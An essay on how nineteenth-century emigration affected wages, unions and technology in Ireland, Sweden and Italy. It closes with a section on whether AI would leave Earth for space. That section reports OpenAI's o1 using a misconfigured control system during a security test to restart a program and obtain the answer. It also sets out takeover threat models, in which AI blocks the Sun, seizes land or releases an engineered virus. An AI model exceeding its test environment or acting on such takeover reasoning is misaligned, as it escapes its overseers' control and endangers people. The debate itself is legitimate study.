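Emigration raised average income far less than it raised wages. In the draft, Irish wages would have been 31% lower without emigration, which implies that emigration raised them by about 45%, but it raised income per head by only about 10%. In Sweden, it raised wages by about 10% and income per head by 2%. For Norway, Taylor and Williamson also found a gain of 2% per head, compared with 6% in an earlier study by Riis and Thonstad.

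One reason is that average income includes land rent and profits as well as wages, so most of the transfer from landowners to workers cancels out in the average.

The other reason is the age of the emigrants. Putting them back into Ireland adds 34% to the population and 45% to its labour. With a labour share of 0.57, output rises by about 26%, which is less than the growth in population, so income per head falls, but only by 8.5% on Taylor and Williamson's formula. When young adults leave a country, fewer workers remain to support its children and old people. If labour's share of income were above about 0.76, the loss of workers would outweigh the gain from less crowding, and emigration would make the average person poorer even as it raised wages.

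Whether emigration relieved population pressure in these countries depends on what one measures. Farm labourers in Ireland probably gained a lot. The average Irish person gained much less, and that average includes landlords who lost.

### Britain and the United States together

Taylor and Williamson's formula treats each country as having one industry. Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton (1993), in *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence*, used general-equilibrium models of Britain and the United States that represent farming, manufacturing and services separately. Workers in the models can move between town and country, and both economies trade with the rest of the world. A computer finds the wages and prices at which supply equals demand in every market, first with the actual labour force of 1910 and then with the labour force that would have existed without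 migration.

By one estimate, without the migration of the previous forty years, the American labour force in 1910 would have been 27% smaller and the British one 16% larger. Wages would have been 34% higher in American cities and 12.2% lower in British ones. American workers earned 62% more than British workers that year, but in the model without migration they would have earned 147% more.

The American figure is almost three times the one in Taylor and Williamson's draft. Some of the difference comes from immigrants' American-born children, whom Williamson and colleagues removed along with the immigrants. If they had removed only the immigrants, the labour force would have been only 18% smaller. Neither comparison is obviously better. The children did compete for jobs, but native-born Americans might have had larger families if there had been fewer immigrants. Williamson and colleagues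 thought this effect would have been small.

Hatton cites a finding that for every 100 foreign-born people who moved into a north-eastern state between 1880 and 1910, about 40 native-born people moved out. Some of the Americans who went west were therefore making way for Europeans, so the American safety valve was also relieving population pressure from Europe.

### When capital follows labour

The main objection to all these estimates is that they hold capital fixed. Suppose a tenth of a country's workers emigrate. The machines and buildings they used now have fewer people to work them, so they yield a lower return. Investors can get a better return in the country where the workers have gone, so some move their money there. Each remaining worker then has less capital to work with, which reverses part of the wage increase caused by emigration. In the receiving country, new investment helps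 raise the wages that immigration had pushed down.

Williamson and colleagues raised this objection to their own estimates. When they let capital move freely, the effect of migration on British wages fell from 12.2% to 6.6% and the effect on American wages from 34% to 9.2%. The published version of Taylor and Williamson's study makes a similar correction, which lowers the share of wage convergence explained by migration from 125% to 70%. Argentina is an exception in Hatton's survey, where its figure falls only from 27% to 25%.

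Emigration still affects wages when capital can move freely, because land is fixed. If labour and capital both left in the same proportion, each remaining worker would have as much capital as before and more land. The extra land was important in the nineteenth century, when farming was a large part of most economies. In a country where land mattered little, emigration would have almost no effect on wages if capital could move freely.

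Williamson and colleagues use free movement of capital as an extreme case, to set a limit. Their figures suggest that it fits Britain better than the United States. In the model, American capital would have grown 0.70% a year more slowly if no capital had followed the immigrants. But foreign investment added only 0.03% a year to American capital between 1870 and 1910. For the model to be right, the United States would have had to send a lot of capital abroad if the immigrants had not come, which seems unlikely for a country with so much unused land.

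British investors sent enough money overseas to slow the growth of capital at home by more than 2% a year. About 45% of it went to North America, Australia and New Zealand, where nearly all British emigrants went. The model requires only 0.25% a year to have followed the emigrants, and the flow to those countries was about four times that. Much of this investment was probably drawn by cheap land and minerals and would have gone there anyway, but the rest was more than enough to meet the model's requirement. The smaller estimate of 6.6% therefore seems more sensible for Britain.

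### Whether trade was already doing the work

Trade can also bring wages in different countries closer together without anyone moving. A country with plenty of land exports food to a crowded country and imports manufactured goods in return. As transport gets cheaper and this trade grows, demand for land falls in the crowded country and demand for labour rises. The Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin developed this idea after the First World War, with the cheap American grain of the previous decades in mind. In the purest version of the theory, trade alone makes wages equal everywhere, leaving no gap for migration to close.

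British and American prices moved closer together. Grain cost 60% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, and 14% more in 1912. The gap for meat and animal fats fell from 93% to 18%, and the gap for iron products from 80% to 20%. Williamson and colleagues put these price changes into their models and found that the changes raised British wages by 19% by 1910 and American wages by less than 1%. British land rents fell by half.

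But higher wages at home would have kept some people from emigrating, and their staying would have held wages down. Once the model includes this response, the British gain from trade falls to 13.7%. American workers had a 67% wage advantage in 1870. These figures imply that by 1910 migration alone would have cut it to about 43%, even with capital moving freely, while trade alone would have cut it to about 47% and both together to about 26%. The advantage was still 62% in 1910 because American industry and resources grew so fast.

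On these numbers, cheap food helped British workers about as much as emigration did. Both depended on New World land, so counting emigrants captures only part of the frontier's benefit to Europe. The effect of emigration is also hard to isolate, because the ships that carried people west came back with grain.

### Ireland after the Famine

Ireland should be the clearest case of emigration raising wages. Its population fell from about 6.5 million in 1851 to 4.4 million in 1911, by which time 30% of living Irish-born people were abroad. Real wages for farm workers doubled over roughly the same period. Unskilled building workers in Ireland earned 58% of the British wage in 1860 and 72% in 1913. Ireland had little new industry outside Belfast, so emigration is a plausible cause of these gains.

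The historian Joseph Lee argued that average Irish income rose partly because the poorest quarter of the population had disappeared, while the survivors' own incomes rose much less. *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914* (Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke, 1994) avoids most of this distortion by following the wages of particular occupations. Even if many labourers died or emigrated, the weekly pay for the same work still shows what the remaining labourers could earn.

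They then had to estimate how many people Ireland would have had without emigration. If birth and death rates had stayed the same, the population would have reached 9.8 million by 1911. But there is some evidence of refilling. Married couples had more children in counties with more emigration, and the historian Cormac Ó Gráda estimated that extra births replaced somewhat less than half of the emigrants. If those births had replaced half, the population without emigration would have been about 6.5 million, the same as in 1851.

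Palmerston and Wilmot Horton could not settle this question in the 1820s, and the answer lies somewhere between their views. Births responded to emigration but did not come close to replacing the people who left. McCulloch had expected Ireland's population to recover within two or three years, but it fell for sixty. The estimate of one half is still uncertain because counties with high emigration were also poorer, and their families may have been larger for other reasons.

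The two population figures imply a labour force 49% or 123% larger than the real one. Boyer and colleagues put both into a general-equilibrium model of Ireland in 1907–8, with capital either fixed or free to move:

| Ireland without emigration since 1851 | Capital fixed | Capital moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Farm wages | 16 to 29% lower | 6 to 11% lower |
| Unskilled urban wages | 19 to 34% lower | 6 to 11% lower |
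| Income per head | 13 to 25% lower | 5 to 9% lower |
| Land rent | 50 to 120% higher | 39 to 96% higher |

If capital is assumed to move, the estimated effect on wages shrinks by about two-thirds, but the effect on rent hardly changes. Irish landowners therefore lost heavily from emigration whether or not capital moved, but how much workers gained is uncertain.

The model also separates emigration from other causes of rising wages. Farm wages grew by 1.07% a year between 1858 and 1908. Without emigration, they would have grown by 0.39 to 0.73% a year with capital fixed, or by 0.84 to 0.96% with capital free to move. So emigration explains between a third and two-thirds of the growth if capital was fixed, and between a tenth and a fifth if it was free to move. The rest of the growth had other causes, such as farmers' adoption of new potato varieties, crop spraying and the milk separator.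 Ó Gráda estimates that Irish farm productivity rose by about a third between 1854 and 1908.

A simpler test can easily overstate the effect. Boyer and colleagues compared farm wages with the number of men in Ireland from year to year. In the long run, each 1% fall in the male population went with a 3.2% rise in wages relative to farm prices, roughly ten times what their model implies. They thought this surprisingly large and pointed out that the number of farm workers had fallen faster than the number of men. Anything else that improved steadily while the population fell could also have inflated the result.

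It is difficult to say which assumption about capital fits Ireland. It was part of the United Kingdom, so British investors faced no foreign currency or courts, but little British capital had come to use Ireland's abundant cheap labour before the Famine. In the model with free capital movement, a larger population attracts enough investment to raise Irish manufacturing employment by 50 to 130%. That seems optimistic given Ireland's earlier history, so the true effect on wages was probably larger than 6 to 11%.

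In *Convergence in the pre-1914 Atlantic economy* (2016), Begley, Geary and Stark objected that earlier wage figures came from a small part of the male workforce, and they estimated an average wage for all Irish wage earners between 1881 and 1911. A few occupations did catch up quickly with Britain, but Irish wages in general caught up more slowly than previous studies had suggested. They also found that the evidence fits a mixture of causes, including emigration, better productivity, more capital and a shift between industries. These findings weaken the argument that Ireland caught up too fast for anything but emigration to explain. Emigration may still have had an effect, since Irish wages might have fallen further behind without it.

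### When the United States closed the door

All this relief depended on other countries' willingness to admit the emigrants. The US Congress had debated restrictions since the 1890s, and in 1917 it overrode President Woodrow Wilson's veto to impose a literacy test. A 1921 law limited yearly immigration from each country to 3% of the number of people from that country counted in the 1910 US census. In 1924 Congress cut the limit to 2% and based it on the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Italy, where emigration had still been rising in 1913, was among the countries that lost most.

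Workers who competed with immigrants had reasons to want immigration restricted. The economist Claudia Goldin, whose work Hatton describes, found that members of the House of Representatives were more likely to support restriction in a 1915 vote if wages in their districts had grown slowly and the foreign-born population had grown fast. American unemployment rose from 5.2% in 1920 to 11.7% in 1921, the year of the first quota. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa tightened their own rules around 1930, when the Depression had already made emigration less attractive.

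If emigration had been raising European wages, they should have stopped catching up with American wages once it ended. They did stop, and Taylor and Williamson suggest that US immigration quotas are part of the reason. But Williamson and colleagues date the halt to the start of the First World War, seven years before the first quota. International lending also collapsed in the same decades, and migration declined even from countries that did not fill their quotas. The interwar years therefore cannot show how much the quotas alone affected European wages.

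The effects are a little easier to see inside the United States. The gap between skilled and unskilled pay narrowed as unskilled immigration dwindled. Fewer native-born Americans left the north-eastern states, and Black workers from the South moved more quickly to northern cities that had been receiving European immigrants. These newcomers filled some of the places that immigrants would have taken, so northern workers did not get the full benefit of the quotas.

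European wages began to catch up again after 1945, about as fast as they had before 1913. Emigration from Europe never returned to its earlier scale, so this second catch-up must have come mostly from other causes, such as investment, trade and new technology.

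## Evidence from villages and regions that people left, 2000s to the present

The national estimates for Europe assume that emigration raises wages, so they can't show that it did. Wage records alone can't show it either, because railways, schools and cheap grain arrived in the same decades that people were emigrating. In recent years, economists have tried to address both problems by comparing hundreds or thousands of places inside one country. The places shared laws, a currency and a national business cycle, but some lost far more of their people than others.

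Simply comparing places with more and less emigration can still mislead. People may leave a village because its main landowner is harsh, and a harsh landowner also keeps wages low and unions out. The villages with the most emigration could then have the weakest unions even if emigration strengthened unions everywhere. Researchers therefore need an instrumental variable, something that affected a place only by making people leave, like those Ferrie used for the American frontier.

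### Frost and distance in Sweden

About 1.3 million people, a quarter of Sweden's population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2019) studies the political effects on the places they left. A working-paper version (Karadja and Prawitz 2018) describes the method and results for about 2,400 municipalities.

Mass emigration from Sweden began after a run of bad harvests in the 1860s. May 1867 was the coldest May in the country's records, and frost killed crops well into the growing season. Karadja and Prawitz counted a month as a frost shock if its number of freezing nights was more than one standard deviation above the average for that place and time of year. They added up the shocks in the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867, and the typical municipality had three. They also measured each municipality's distance from Gothenburg or Malmö, the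 ports that handled more than 95% of emigrants.

Karadja and Prawitz used only the combination of frost and distance to a port as their instrument, reasoning that the same frost should drive out more people where the journey to a port was short and cheap. They controlled for the separate effects of frost and distance because neither would be a good instrument alone. A ruined harvest might change local politics directly, for example by leaving more people in need of poor relief, and places near Gothenburg differed from remote ones in many ways.

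Suppose frost raises emigration by 30% in municipalities near a port and by 10% in those far away. Suppose it also raises later union membership by 3 percentage points near the port and by 1 point far away. Attributing the extra 2 points to the extra 20% of emigration gives an estimate that each 10% of emigration adds one point to union membership.

The frosts lasted only a few years but raised emigration for decades, partly because up to half of later emigrants travelled on tickets from relatives in America. A one-standard-deviation increase in the frost-and-port measure was associated with about 14% more emigration over the next fifty years.

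All this assumes that frost had no extra effect on politics near the ports except through emigration. That could be false if, for example, farmers near Gothenburg found work in the city after a bad harvest, so that the same frost did them less harm. Karadja and Prawitz therefore allowed frost to have a different effect near towns and near large trading ports, and their estimates hardly changed. Frost outside the growing season, which doesn't damage crops, affected neither emigration nor politics. Their measure was also unrelated to death rates and population growth before the emigration began. These checks make the assumption more believable, but they cover only the alternatives that someone has thought of and can measure.

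### Unions, strikes and votes

The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in 1970 that an easy exit might weaken protest, because the most dissatisfied people would leave. Karadja and Prawitz found the opposite in Sweden.

| Outcome | Effect of 10% more emigration |
|---|---|
| Share of people in a union or the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | +0.2 percentage points |
| Share of people who joined the general strike of 1909 | +0.3 points |
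| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | +1.2 points |
| Voter turnout, 1911–1921 | +0.8 points |

The left-wing parties won 24% of the vote on average in these elections, so the effect on voting is large. The effect on membership first appears in 1900, which makes sense because the whole movement had only 2,308 members in 1890. (The working paper says that doubling emigration raised membership by 2.3 points. This seems to be a slip, since the estimate is for a one-unit rise in the logarithm of emigration, which multiplies emigration by 2.7. A doubling would give about 1.6.)

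Municipalities with more emigration also spent more on welfare. The working paper estimates that doubling emigration raised spending by 1.1 kronor per person in 1919, or 40% of the average, though the true figure is probably nearer 0.8 kronor because of the same error. The difference already existed in 1918, when local votes were still allocated by income and property, and a rich resident could have up to 40 votes. So the people who paid most of the taxes were choosing to spend more where emigration had been high.

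Emigration might also have changed who was left to vote. If opponents of unions were more likely to emigrate, membership rates would rise without anyone changing their mind. Karadja and Prawitz assumed, as an extreme case, that no emigrant would have joined the movement, and still found an effect on membership.

In a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), an economist at Stockholm University, rejected the findings and argued that about 30% of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data. Because the method compares proportions, this would do little harm unless the records were worse in some kinds of places than in others. After 1895 the data come only from passenger lists, which gave a home town that was often hard to match to a municipality. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”*, replied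 that his own test contradicted his argument and that two tests of their own found no bias. They also said that he had controlled for frost so finely that he had removed most of the variation the method needs.

A later version of the comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), added that the study should have allowed for migration within Sweden. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), Pettersson-Lidbom reported in the published comment that the study's results did not hold with different control variables, a different measure of emigration or a more suitable calculation of the margin of error.

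The objection about margins of error has some merit. The weather records for 1864 to 1867 come from only 32 stations, and municipalities near the same station share its frost record, so the 2,400 municipalities provide much less evidence than 2,400 independent records would. The frost-and-port estimate for membership is also more than twice as large as the one from a simple comparison, which is a little worrying. Karadja and Prawitz suggest that emigration was heaviest where employers were strongest, which would hide some of its effect in the simple comparison. But the gap could also mean that the frost-and-port estimate includes the effect of something besides emigration. They find an effect on left-wing voting as late as 2014, which would be remarkably persistent if real. The direction of the main results is plausible, but their size is uncertain.

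### The power of being able to leave

Karadja and Prawitz think that emigration strengthened workers partly because those who stayed could credibly threaten to leave. Suppose a worker adds 100 kronor a month to an employer's income and could earn 40 elsewhere in Sweden. If worker and employer split the difference evenly, the wage is 70. If a brother in Minnesota then offers to send a ticket, and moving there is worth the equivalent of 60 kronor a month after allowing for the upheaval, the wage rises to 80 even if the worker stays.

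A Swede with a prepaid ticket and relatives to stay with could make this threat much more credibly than the eastern labourers Turner had in mind.

The option to emigrate was especially valuable to union members, because employers routinely fired, evicted and blacklisted them. In the town of Ljusne, one employer owned all the buildings and banned political and union organising. After a clash with the local Social Democrats in 1906, their leaders lost their jobs and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America, and newspapers across Sweden reported it. One organiser who had lost his job said there were "only two places in the world for us, Ljusne or America". Unions in Stockholm encouraged such emigration and ran English classes for members who wanted to leave.

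The evidence for this channel is indirect. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* presents it as one possible explanation. Places with strong ties to America sent more emigrants in years when the American economy was strong relative to Sweden's, which suggests that people left for better pay as well as to join their families. Their employers presumably knew this. Karadja and Prawitz found little sign that American ideas were responsible, since emigration did not increase membership of temperance lodges or free churches, which had much closer links to America than the unions did.

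Landowners worried about losing workers. In 1904 the Swedish parliament debated whether to help poor farmers buy small plots so that they would stay in the country. The minister of agriculture discussed whether to keep the subsidy so small that the new owners "would invariably need to seek employment with others". Wakefield had wanted high land prices in the colonies for a similar reason. Sweden did not restrict emigration in this period, but Italy did. Gomellini and Ó Gráda (2019), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Italy and Ireland*, say that northern industrialists and southern landowners feared higher wages, and that their concerns supported laws in 1868 and 1873 to limit departures. Italians became free to leave only in 1901.

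### Farm wages and machines

Higher wages would be the most direct sign of stronger bargaining, but wage figures are available only for whole counties. Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022), in *Mass Migration and Technological Change*, compared the pay of unskilled farm labourers in 23 counties and found that 10% more emigration was associated with 7 to 11 percentage points more real wage growth between 1860 and 1914. Wages rose several-fold over those years, so the final wage was only about 2% higher.

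This result is a correlation and does not use the frost-and-port instrument. The abstract of an earlier version, Karadja and Prawitz's *Mass Migration, Cheap Labor, and Innovation*, lists higher farm wages among the effects of emigration, but the published article reports only a positive relationship in county data. The 2018 working paper on politics has a similar result for the years up to 1910, and also finds faster wage growth in counties with a higher average frost-and-port measure. That finding slightly strengthens the case that emigration raised wages, but 23 counties are very few, and those with more emigration may have differed in other ways.

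The evidence on technology covers individual municipalities and does use the instrument. Andersson and colleagues found that 10% more emigration led to about 6% more patents between 1867 and 1914. The effect was close to zero in the 1860s and grew with each decade. It was largest for farming, food and machinery. In 1910, farms in high-emigration municipalities had fewer unskilled workers for each draft animal, mainly because they used more horses, which pulled the new mowing and binding machines. Factories there used more machine power relative to the value of their output.

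They think emigration made labour expensive, which gave people a reason to invent and buy labour-saving machines. Emigrants could also have brought ideas back from America, but the study found little evidence of this. Patents in high-emigration places were not concentrated in the fields where Americans patented most, and inventors there seldom had the same occupations as returning emigrants. The results rely on the same instrument as the study of politics, so Pettersson-Lidbom's doubts about it apply here too.

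The machines had mixed effects on workers. More equipment can make each worker more productive and raise pay, but a reaping machine can also replace a worker who has left. In 1964 the United States ended a long-running programme that admitted Mexican farm workers, and growers turned to machines and to crops that needed less labour. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that farm wages rose no faster in the states that had depended on these workers than in other states. In Sweden, emigration seems to have moved workers from farms into industry, and profits per industrial worker rose. This shift was better for people who could get factory jobs than for those who could not.

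### Whether the places filled up again

Swedish municipalities largely replaced the people who emigrated. By 1890, those with more emigration did not have significantly smaller populations. Karadja and Prawitz estimate that for every ten emigrants, a municipality had about eight other residents it would not otherwise have had. Most of them would have moved elsewhere in Sweden if America had not been such an attractive alternative. Malthus expected births to replace emigrants, and women in municipalities with more emigration did have more young children, but this mattered less.

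This refills the municipality but not the country. If one farmhand goes to Chicago and another stays on the farm instead of moving to Stockholm, the village is as full as before and Stockholm has one fewer worker than it would have had. Some of the relief therefore went to the cities. Comparing municipalities can miss relief that spreads this way, because wages also rise in the comparison municipalities. The refilling also explains how workers in high-emigration places could gain without becoming scarcer, since their threat to leave would have been just as credible in a village that had refilled.

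In Ireland, where extra births replaced only some of the emigrants, marriage became less common as wages rose, the opposite of what Malthus expected. According to commonly cited census figures, about one in eight women in their late forties or early fifties had never married in 1851, compared with about one in four in 1911. Parents increasingly left the whole farm to one child, who often waited years to inherit before marrying. Siblings who didn't inherit could emigrate, and many of those who stayed remained single.

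Parts of Italy did not refill. In *Outmigration and Long‑Run Economic Development*, Fontana, Manacorda and colleagues (2025) studied the departure of more than 10 million people between 1890 and 1920. As an instrument for emigration, they used differences in how early municipalities learned about opportunities abroad. Places with more emigration became less populated and stayed that way, and around 2000 they were also poorer and less educated. In an earlier version, *Outmigration and Economic Development*, they report that the instrument was unrelated to population before mass emigration began, which makes it less likely that these places were already in decline.

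So none of the three countries fits Malthus's prediction. Falling fertility also helped any gains last. Sweden's birth rate fell from about 30 per thousand people in the 1870s to about 14 in the early 1930s. Births exceeded deaths by 12 per thousand in the 1870s and by fewer than 3 in the 1930s. In the land-and-labour model, a region that loses a tenth of its workers takes about nine years to replace them at the 1870s growth rate and about forty at the 1930s rate.

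The change in how people responded to higher wages was even more important. By the early twentieth century, families were having fewer children while wages rose, so the births that Malthus expected to wipe out any gain did not come. A country that had lost workers could then remain less crowded than it would otherwise have been, for as long as land was scarce enough to matter. Emigration therefore only had to last until population growth slowed. But it probably wasn't the main reason for that slowdown, since French birth rates began to fall much earlier and France had very little emigration.

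The Italian results are harder to reconcile with the land-and-labour model, which assumes that technology does not change when people leave. Fontana and colleagues found that depopulation slowed the move from farming into manufacturing and services. A town that loses much of its population may lose shops, schools and the chance of attracting a factory. In Sweden, by contrast, emigration seems to have sped up the move into industry.

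Sweden and Italy started from different positions. Sweden had introduced universal basic schooling in 1842, and much of its industry was in the countryside, near iron and timber, so farm workers could change jobs without going far. Swedish municipalities also largely maintained their populations. The studies also cover different periods, with the Swedish one ending around the First World War and the Italian one following places to the end of the twentieth century. Italian labourers may have earned more in 1910 because their neighbours had left, even though their villages were poorer ninety years later. Alternatively, one of the instruments may be flawed. Italian towns that heard early about America might have differed in other ways that affected their growth, such as access to markets.

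### Returning emigrants, money and lost skills

Many Italians went abroad for only a few years. Gomellini and Ó Gráda report that returns equalled almost 30% of departures between 1905 and 1914. In the 1910s, 1.2 million Italians left for the United States, but the number of Italian-born people there rose by less than 0.3 million. Deaths explain part of the difference. Almost a fifth of Swedish emigrants eventually returned, compared with at most about a tenth of the Irish who crossed the Atlantic. Irish families held wakes for people about to leave because they did not expect to see them again.

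Emigration brings less relief when some emigrants return. If a tenth of the workers in the land-and-labour model leave and three in ten of them come back, the lasting wage gain is 2.9% instead of 4.3%. But returning workers may bring savings and skills, and emigrants who stay abroad can send money, which helps their families without adding to the number of workers at home. For Sweden this money came to less than 1% of national income. The flow to Ireland was larger, and a 1914 study quoted by Karadja and Prawitz called Sweden's "almost insignificant" compared with Italy's. Nobody knows how much of the Swedish money paid for more relatives to emigrate.

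A country can also lose the people it most needs. During the Irish Famine of the late 1840s, about a million people left for good, and Gomellini and Ó Gráda think even more people would have died if those emigrants had stayed. But most emigrants had to pay for their own passage, so emigration did not help many of the poorest. People who went to the United States at the height of the Famine tended to be more skilled than those who followed later.

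Gomellini and Ó Gráda cite a study of heights, a rough guide to childhood nutrition, which suggests that Italian emigrants were worse off than the average Italian but better off than their own neighbours. Both can be true if poor districts sent the most emigrants. Villages could then lose their more capable people while the national average hardly fell.

The chance to emigrate can also encourage people to study. Suppose 20 of every 100 young people in a district would normally go to school, and the hope of a job in America raises this to 40. If 15 of those 40 leave and everyone else stays, 25 of the remaining 85 have been to school, or 29%, so the district is better educated than it would have been without emigration. If 25 leave, the share returns to 20%, and if more leave, it falls further.

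Some Italians at the time thought they saw this happening. Primary school enrolment in Sicily rose from 54.5 per thousand inhabitants in 1902 to 73.5 in 1907, and the statistician Francesco Coletti credited emigration. He wrote that fathers in the United States sent letters home to Calabria saying that their children must go to school. But a 1904 law had extended compulsory schooling to the age of twelve, which may also have raised enrolment. Fontana and colleagues' comparison of municipalities is better evidence for the long run, and it points to lower educational attainment where more people left.

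## Whether the resources of space would lead AI to leave Earth alone, 2023 to 2026

Europeans emigrated to places where land was cheap and wages were high, and their departure probably raised the pay of many who stayed. Some writers expect AI systems to relieve pressure on humans in a similar way, by leaving for space. Machines need energy and minerals, space holds far more of both than Earth does, and machines can survive there more easily than people can. On this view, humans and AI systems may compete for Earth for a while, but the competition will end once the machines have somewhere better to go.

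### The case that AI would move out

Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist, gives an ecological version of the argument in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It begins with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. The general rule is that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. Bardi thinks that resource for humans and AI is sunlit land, which people need for crops and machines would need for solar panels, so the machines could crowd people out without intending harm.

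Two species can share a resource, however, if each does better in a different place. Trees usually shade out grass, but grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. Bardi expects something similar for AI. Solar panels work best in deserts, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. Panels work better still in space, where they would constantly receive 1,360 watts per square metre, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He expects AI systems to move mostly into orbit and to get many of their minerals from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, which have weaker gravity to overcome.

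Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar forecast some years earlier. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he told the AI for Good Global Summit that AIs would realise that most resources lie outside Earth's "thin film of biosphere" and would expand to where humans cannot follow.

The argument is most convincing as a claim about prices. If solar power in orbit becomes cheap, AI companies will pay less for a sunny field in Spain, just as cheap American grain lowered the rent of British farmland. People who want the field for something else will face less competition. The argument holds even if the AI systems care nothing for people, as long as they have to pay for the land they use.

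But cheaper land still has value. People know asteroids hold enormous amounts of metal, but they still mine in Australia because it costs less. Technology that lets AI systems build in orbit would probably also help them build on Earth. The comparison with a treeline is weak because a tree above the line dies, while a solar panel under cloud just produces less electricity. Bardi accepts that panels could cover the cloudy regions too, but he expects a shortage of minerals to prevent it, since AI systems would put their limited supply of panels where sunlight is strongest.

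Bardi's forecast also leaves humans with much less than they have now. AI systems might keep some land near the equator, and they would mine whatever ores remain on Earth. A smaller human population would live in the temperate and polar regions, recycling metal from the ruins of today's cities, and might have to go back to farming. Bardi notes that few people have traditionally lived in the deserts where solar panels work best. The people already living on the Great Plains were also few, and they lost nearly all of their land.

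Even temporary competition could do permanent damage. Hide hunters finished off the bison herds in less than twenty years, and the nations that had depended on the bison were still poorer a century later. Bardi adds to his ecological argument at the end of his essay, where he hopes that AI systems will be merciful and remember who made them. He calls this part highly speculative.

### Yudkowsky's reply

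Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argued against the idea that the size of space would lead AI to leave Earth alone in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Yudkowsky imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). Leaving a gap for the light that now reaches Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. He compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but that doesn't mean he would give it to a stranger, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of a superintelligence and Earth's sunlight.

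Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI does not have to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy stored in Earth's plants and animals, because "it can just harvest both". Unlike emigrants, who had to give up their old lives to start new ones, an AI can send copies into space and keep running on Earth.

This frontier also differs from the American one in that Earth depends on it for sunlight. Settling Iowa did not take rain from Massachusetts, but collectors around the Sun could take Earth's light before any machine landed here. Soares expects that Earth would freeze. The collectors would eventually radiate the energy as heat, and enough of it might reach Earth to prevent that, but plants cannot grow on infrared light.

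Readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one count in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Others replied that he chooses the causes he gives to, and that any given stranger is unlikely to benefit. A better objection is that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, a request that many people would grant to a stranger. But whether an AI would grant it also depends on what the AI wants, and Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted humans to live could easily keep them alive. He adds that it would not need a large solar system to do so. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

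Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight when a few gigawatts might be enough for it. He answers briefly that a company would treat an unambitious AI as a failed product and build another. He gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that took a computer-security test in 2024. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources for itself.

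Competition is a stronger reason. *On Eating the Sun* argues that if several groups of AI systems compete, those with more machines will have an advantage, and most of the matter within four light years that could be used to build them is in the Sun. A group without rivals could safely wait before doing anything irreversible, but the essay predicts that it would also use the Sun within 10,000 years. Some AI systems might be content with very little, but their restraint would preserve Earth's sunlight only if they were also willing and able to stop the others.

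### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect peaceful coexistence often say that humans could pay for their sunlight through trade. They cite the economist David Ricardo's theorem that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
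|---|---|---|
| For 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| For 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Sylvania is worse than Freedonia at making both hotdogs and buns, but it is less bad at hotdogs. It makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, then swaps 15 of the hotdogs for 30 Freedonian buns, which saves both countries time.

Ricardo's theorem guarantees that both sides can gain from trade at some price, as long as their relative costs differ and trading itself costs little. It assumes that each country keeps its land and workers whatever happens, so it compares trade with isolation and leaves out conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's land would save it three hours, and the fighting would take only one, Freedonia would do better to take the land. This is the choice in the raid-or-trade model.

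The theorem also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an acre can feed a person whose work earns 10 a year, or hold machines that earn 100. The machines' owners will bid the rent up towards 100. A landowner can live well on that rent, but someone without land may not earn enough to buy food, even if they can still find work, as Ricardo would predict. Yudkowsky and Soares both use horses as an example. Americans kept roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were still relatively good at some jobs, but they owned nothing and their work no longer paid for their hay. Soares notes that most of the remaining horses are there because people like them.

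Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America. Ricardo's theorem did not make it more profitable for Europeans to trade with Native Americans than to take their land, because their labor "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The history mostly supports this. Europeans traded with Native peoples for furs for more than two centuries, but the peoples who supplied the furs still lost their land.

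A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave a better argument for peace, which was that an AI could lose more than it gained by killing people for their atoms. People would resist fiercely, and other AI systems might stop trusting it. The atoms in human bodies are worth very little when there are plenty elsewhere, so even a war with small losses might not be worthwhile. Another commenter replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could release an engineered virus and kill everyone before anyone could respond. The first commenter answered that such technology would arrive gradually and that people would have time to build defences.

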